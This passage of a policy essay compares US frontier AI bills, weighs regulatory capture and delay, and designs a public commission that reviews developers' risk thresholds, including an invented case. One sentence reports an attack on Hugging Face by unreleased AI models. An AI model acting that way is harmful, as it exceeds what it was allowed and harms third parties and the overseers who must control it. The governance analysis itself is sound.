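Trahan released a revised version in November that lets states pass stronger laws, and two new proposals followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

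| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main demand on developers | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet government safety standards, including for models used only internally |
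| Main weakness | Developers keep the most discretion | Approval applies to release, and a model can do harm before then | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. The bill is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, because Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The sponsors of all three will probably have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

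The bills mainly let officials act on the public's behalf, but the SAFE AI Act could give people rights of their own. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If injured people could bring these claims themselves, a shopkeeper could sue the developer of an AI agent that emptied the shop's accounts, even if she had never been the developer's customer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat's separate draft from October would also make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. But a lawsuit helps only after the harm, and the illustrator may have lost her commissions without anyone breaking a law.

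The other right comes from ordinary administrative law. When a US agency makes a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment, and respond to the significant points. A court can strike the regulation down if the agency ignores them. If the Commerce Department set safety standards this way, any member of the public would have the right to object and some assurance that the department would respond. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding standards, so it offers fewer opportunities to do this. Everyone would have the same right to comment, but companies could make more use of it than parents because they have more lawyers to write comments.

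Campaigners have not made public participation a priority either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, sent Senate leaders their minimum conditions for a federal law. The groups wanted binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to do more. They did not ask for the public to help set the standards.

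### The case against binding powers

Companies have a reason to try to capture a regulator that can block their models, and they already help to write the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Safety advocates could object only because somebody had leaked the draft. After they did, Anthropic said it would revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

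The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. A regulator that hires from the companies it oversees will tend to share their assumptions, though such moves are not evidence of wrongdoing. The original FRONTIER Act addressed part of this risk through a yearly Government Accountability Office report on whether auditors were still independent of developers. The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to add such checks more than a reason to leave companies unregulated, since unregulated companies already set their own rules.

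Delay is a more practical objection. A developer that needs approval for every new version may also have to wait before it can fix a dangerous flaw. OpenAI's plan would therefore have CAISI evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes, with no power to block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. That would protect companies from a slow regulator, but it would also give them a reason to lobby against funding it. If models instead had to wait until the evaluation was finished, officials could block a product by doing nothing. A fast route for safety fixes would reduce the harm from waiting without letting new models be released unevaluated.

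Opponents also warn that strict rules would make US developers lose ground to competitors abroad, above all in China. The risk is real for rules that slow research, such as the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in capabilities. It is smaller for a duty to publish reasons or report an incident, which takes staff time but doesn't make the model worse. A law can even remove a competitive disadvantage among US companies by applying to all of them. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants to require every developer to accept independent monitors, so that companies that volunteer are not the only ones under scrutiny.

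Binding powers also need democratic authority, and several of these bodies have little. Nobody elected Anthropic's trustees or Meta's Oversight Board. Frazier argues that Americans distrust Congress too much to accept its choice of a model's values. That distrust does not give the Council's 100 members authority, however. Congress could give the Council some of its own authority by creating it in law, as it does with juries. But the Council would choose the rules for models that hundreds of millions of people might use, whereas a jury applies elected legislators' rules to one case at a time.

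## A worked design for public input into frontier AI decisions

Lay people could help make some of a developer's decisions without having a regulator's power to block a model. Timing largely determines which decisions, because developers revise their rules every few months but may release models every few weeks.

### What developers decide, and how often

| Decision | Recent example | How often |
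|---|---|---|
| Rules for model behaviour | Anthropic's constitution for Claude, January 2026 | Every few months to a year or more |
| Risk thresholds in the safety framework | Five versions of Anthropic's policy, February to July 2026 | About every five weeks in that period |
| Release of one model | Four Google models in seven weeks, autumn 2026 | Every few weeks |
| Keeping a model for internal use | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Whenever a new model is ready for staff |
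| Pace of development | Anthropic's six-week training delay, November 2026 | Rarely |

A risk threshold is a level of capability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Another threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic treats this threshold as met if, for example, AI progress doubles in speed, fitting two years of progress into one, and automation is a plausible cause. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined yearly gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold.

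At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company does not have to publish a change until the day it takes effect. OpenAI has also been revising its thresholds and was rewriting its framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

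Outsiders have already improved one threshold. Readers of version 3.0 noticed that "doubling" could refer to researchers' productivity instead of progress itself, and Anthropic clarified the wording five weeks later, according to its change log. But some changes loosen a commitment. In May 2025, Anthropic added more kinds of insider to the attackers that its security standard did not have to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

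Version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's commitments further. Anthropic had promised to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now says it cannot commit to all the safeguards it recommends for the industry unless other developers adopt them too. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Release decisions come faster. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic publishes a full risk report only every three to six months, though it adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

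Outsiders find it harder to follow decisions about models that stay inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Staff are also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face by unreleased models supports this, so a public body should examine internal models as well as releases.

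Decisions about pace are rare but affect everything else. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so it had time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. The company has also paused general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI has paused training and evaluation of its most capable models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*).

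The companies took these steps voluntarily and can reverse them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes five principles for legislation, covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Public participation is not one of them.

### Rules in advance

Suppose a citizens' assembly takes eight weeks to recruit, meets for four weekends over the next eight weeks, and needs two more to write its recommendations. That total of 18 weeks is quick compared with Climate Assembly UK, which took about ten months from sending invitations in November 2019 to publishing its report in September 2020, partly because of the pandemic. If Google released models at its autumn 2026 rate, it would release about ten more while the 18-week assembly considered one.

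Holding each model back until the assembly had finished would delay its release by about 18 weeks. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Users could also lose out if they had to keep using an older model while a safer replacement was held back.

An assembly could instead set rules once a year, and a small standing panel could apply them to particular cases. The rules would have to depend on facts that the panel can check or that an evaluator can establish. "Release only safe models" would leave lay people to settle a question on which experts disagree. An assembly might adopt these rules instead:

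1. A developer may not relax a threshold that a model has already reached, unless an independent evaluator confirms that the test behind it was flawed.
2. A developer that wants to relax a safeguard must say who would bear the extra risk.
3. A developer must monitor models that only its staff use at least as closely as those it has released.
4. A developer may tighten a safeguard or fix a dangerous flaw immediately, and explain afterwards.

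Each rule also has to specify who decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before said that the company's newest released model had not met it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one was about the company's research and the other about a single model. A rule that applied "once the threshold is met" would have left the panel unsure whether it had a case.

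This arrangement works less well for decisions about pace, because an assembly could not judge how much danger a given slowdown would remove. For those decisions, the panel would therefore only check whether a developer had kept promises such as the 14-day wait, and publish the answer.

### The Commission

The Frontier AI Public Commission would be a US nonprofit that has a contract with each participating developer. The contract would cover rules for model behaviour, risk thresholds, and the conditions for using a model internally. A developer would have to give notice before loosening any of these, and could not make the change until it had answered the panel's recommendations, though it could refuse them. The Commission would have no power over a release that complied with the existing rules.

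**Board.** A twelve-member board would oversee the Commission. The Democratic and Republican leaders in Congress would choose two members each. Former assembly members would elect four from among themselves. The developers and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, would choose two each. Passing a budget or renewing the director's two-year contract would require votes from at least three of the four elected members. People acting for the public could therefore withhold money or remove the director, which few existing bodies allow.

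**Funders.** Developers, government and foundations would each provide a third of the money. They would pay into a trust three years in advance, so that no funder could close the Commission after an unwelcome recommendation.

**Staff.** The Commission would employ about 25 people, eight of them with technical training. No staff member could handle a case about a developer that had employed them in the previous two years.

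**Assembly and panel.** Each year, a lottery would choose 100 people for an assembly, with targets for age, region, education and similar characteristics. The standing panel would have 24 members serving 18-month terms, with eight replaced every six months. Former assembly members would fill 18 of the seats by lot, so most of the panel would already know the subject. A separate lottery would fill the other six from people who had registered a harm from AI, such as an illustrator who has lost commissions or a parent worried about a chatbot. The board would have to decide what counts as a harm, and people would dispute its decisions. A random panel of 24 would have a 29% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population, which is one reason to leave the rules to the assembly.

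**Confidential access.** The Commission would have three levels of access:

| Who | What they see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The old and new wording, the developer's reasons, and redacted test results | Anything |
| Panel members | The test results with fewer redactions, in a secure room and under a confidentiality agreement | Their recommendation, reasons and votes |
| Three technical staff and an outside evaluator | All the relevant evidence, but not the model's weights or instructions for making weapons | Whether the hidden evidence supports the developer, and whether it could change a reader's conclusion |

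Anthropic already divides access in a similar way. It publishes a redacted risk report, shows a fuller version to staff with regular clearance, and shares the complete one with at least 200 employees. When its policy requires an outside review, reviewers see everything except what the company must legally withhold, and they comment on whether the public redactions are justified. Three more readers would add little to the risk of a leak if they faced penalties as serious as those for employees.

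**Publication and replies.** The Commission would publish every notice, recommendation, vote and reply. A developer would have five working days to ask the Commission to remove secrets from a recommendation, but could not have a criticism removed. If the developer refused to provide evidence, the Commission would publish the request and the refusal. The developer would have 14 days to answer the panel and 60 days to answer an assembly's yearly recommendations. The panel could return an answer once if the answer ignored a point or gave no reason.

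### What it would cost

Citizens' assemblies vary widely in cost. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of £520,000 for 108 members, and France's climate convention cost about €5.4 million for 150. In today's dollars, those are roughly $8,000 and $50,000 per member. The Boston consensus conference, at $64,000 for 15 people in 1997, comes to about $9,000 each. The Commission's annual budget might look like this:

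| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | $2.0 million | Assumption: 100 members at $20,000 each, between the British and French costs |
| Panel | $0.5 million | Assumption: 24 members, each with 30 paid days at $300 and 12 trips at $1,000 |
| Staff | $5.5 million | Assumption: 25 people at an average of $220,000, including benefits |
| Outside evaluations | $0.6 million | Four reviews, each with the staff time METR reported for its first assessment under its new access at Anthropic. Assumption: $300,000 per person per year |
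| Offices, secure rooms, legal advice and translation | $0.9 million | Assumption |
| Reserve | $0.5 million | Assumption: about 5% |
| **Total** | **$10.0 million** | |

That is slightly more than the IPCC's annual budget. Each of the three groups of funders would pay about $3.3 million a year, and the trust would need $30 million at the start. If the assembly cost as much per member as the French one, the annual total would rise to $13 million.

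Pay is the least certain assumption because staff account for more than half of the budget. Developers can offer experienced researchers several times $220,000. The Commission would have to find people willing to earn less, or employ fewer of them and rely more on outside evaluators.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose the Commission opens in 2027 and its first assembly adopts the four rules. Larch, an invented developer, has promised not to put a model on general release if it can break into more than two of 20 well-defended test networks without human help. In February 2028, its new model breaks into four. Larch proposes raising the limit to five, arguing that the test networks are out of date and that its filters would stop most attackers.

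Larch could have kept the limit and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI took that course in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, when Astra became its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Because Larch wants to change the limit instead, it has to notify the Commission:

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Larch publishes the old and new wording, its reasons, and the name of the model. The change goes on hold. |
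| 8 March | The Commission publishes a plain summary and invites comments. Rule 1 applies because the model has already passed the old limit. |
| 9–22 March | Three technical staff and an outside evaluator examine the test results at Larch's offices. |
| 25–26 March | The panel questions Larch, the evaluator and an independent critic together, then votes. |
| 29 March | Larch receives the draft recommendation and can ask for redactions. |
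| 5 April | The Commission publishes the recommendation. |
| 19 April | Larch replies. |
| 24 April | The panel returns one answer that gives no reason. |
| 1 May | Larch publishes its completed reply. |

The evaluator finds that eight of the 20 networks run software that its makers no longer support. The model broke into three of those eight and one of the other 12, so Larch was partly right about the test. One success in 12 is about 8%, which is below the old limit of two in 20, or 10%. But 12 networks are too few to be sure, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 38%, the top of the 95% confidence interval. Panel members can ask Larch whether it accepts that figure instead of calculating it themselves, and the evaluator and the critic are there to challenge the answer.

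The panel votes 17 to seven to recommend keeping the limit at 10%, replacing the old networks, and testing the model on many more networks before general release. It also asks Larch to publish the new results. The minority wants an independent test of Larch's filters as well.

Larch agrees to run the new test and keep the limit, but refuses to publish the results and does not explain why. When the panel sends that answer back, Larch says that results for individual networks could help attackers, and agrees to publish the overall score.

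The case takes 56 days, two weeks longer than the minimum delay Anthropic chose for its own pretraining. The hold applies only to the looser threshold, so Larch can keep releasing models that meet the old one. California's SB 53 would also require Larch to publish a justification for a material change to its framework, but only within 30 days after the change. With notice beforehand, the Commission can record that Larch planned to raise the limit from two to five but kept it at two, which is a traceable case of uptake.

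Larch could also have raised the limit to five and explained its decision. Legislators and customers would then have known what the evaluator found, but the Commission could not have stopped the release.

### How the design could fail

The numbers in this table are judgements about when the board should start to worry:

| Failure | Early sign | What the board could do |
|---|---|---|
| One funder dominates | One source provides more than 40% of a year's income, or asks about a pending case before paying | Draw on the trust and find another funder before accepting more |
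| Secrecy leaves the panel uninformed | Developers refuse more than one in five requests for evidence | Publish the refusals and have the panel withhold judgement |
| Replies change nothing | After ten recommendations, developers have changed only wording | Publish the record and consider closing the panel |
| The unwilling gain a veto | Cases miss their deadlines because a developer disputes the facts or demands consensus | Decide by majority on the evidence available |
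| A company leaves | It moves commitments into documents the contract does not cover, or stops sending senior staff to hearings | Publish the change and enforce the notice period |

A developer's departure would be the hardest failure to prevent. The contract could require a year's notice and keep the company's money in the trust, but it could not make the company cooperate willingly during that year. Developers that stayed would face delays their rivals avoided. Anthropic gave a similar reason for loosening its own commitments.

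A law could bind every leading developer, and Anthropic says in its policy that third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. But if the Commission waited for a law, or for every company to sign, the most reluctant developer could keep it from ever opening. It would do better to start with two developers and publish the names of those that declined.

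Secrecy is harder to notice, because a panel can keep meeting and voting without the evidence that matters most. Lay members would be less able than METR's staff to tell what a developer had left out, so they would depend on the panel's technical staff to say publicly when the panel did not know enough to decide. Staff who hoped to work for a developer later would have a reason to keep quiet, so the two-year rule should also apply to jobs they take after leaving.

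A developer could also meet every deadline and give reasons for every refusal, but make only changes that require no sacrifice. A new director would not solve this, because the developers would be at fault. If the record showed no change that required a sacrifice after two or three years, the elected board members could refuse to pass another budget. Closing the panel would end what little influence it had, but developers could no longer cite it as proof that they had involved the public.
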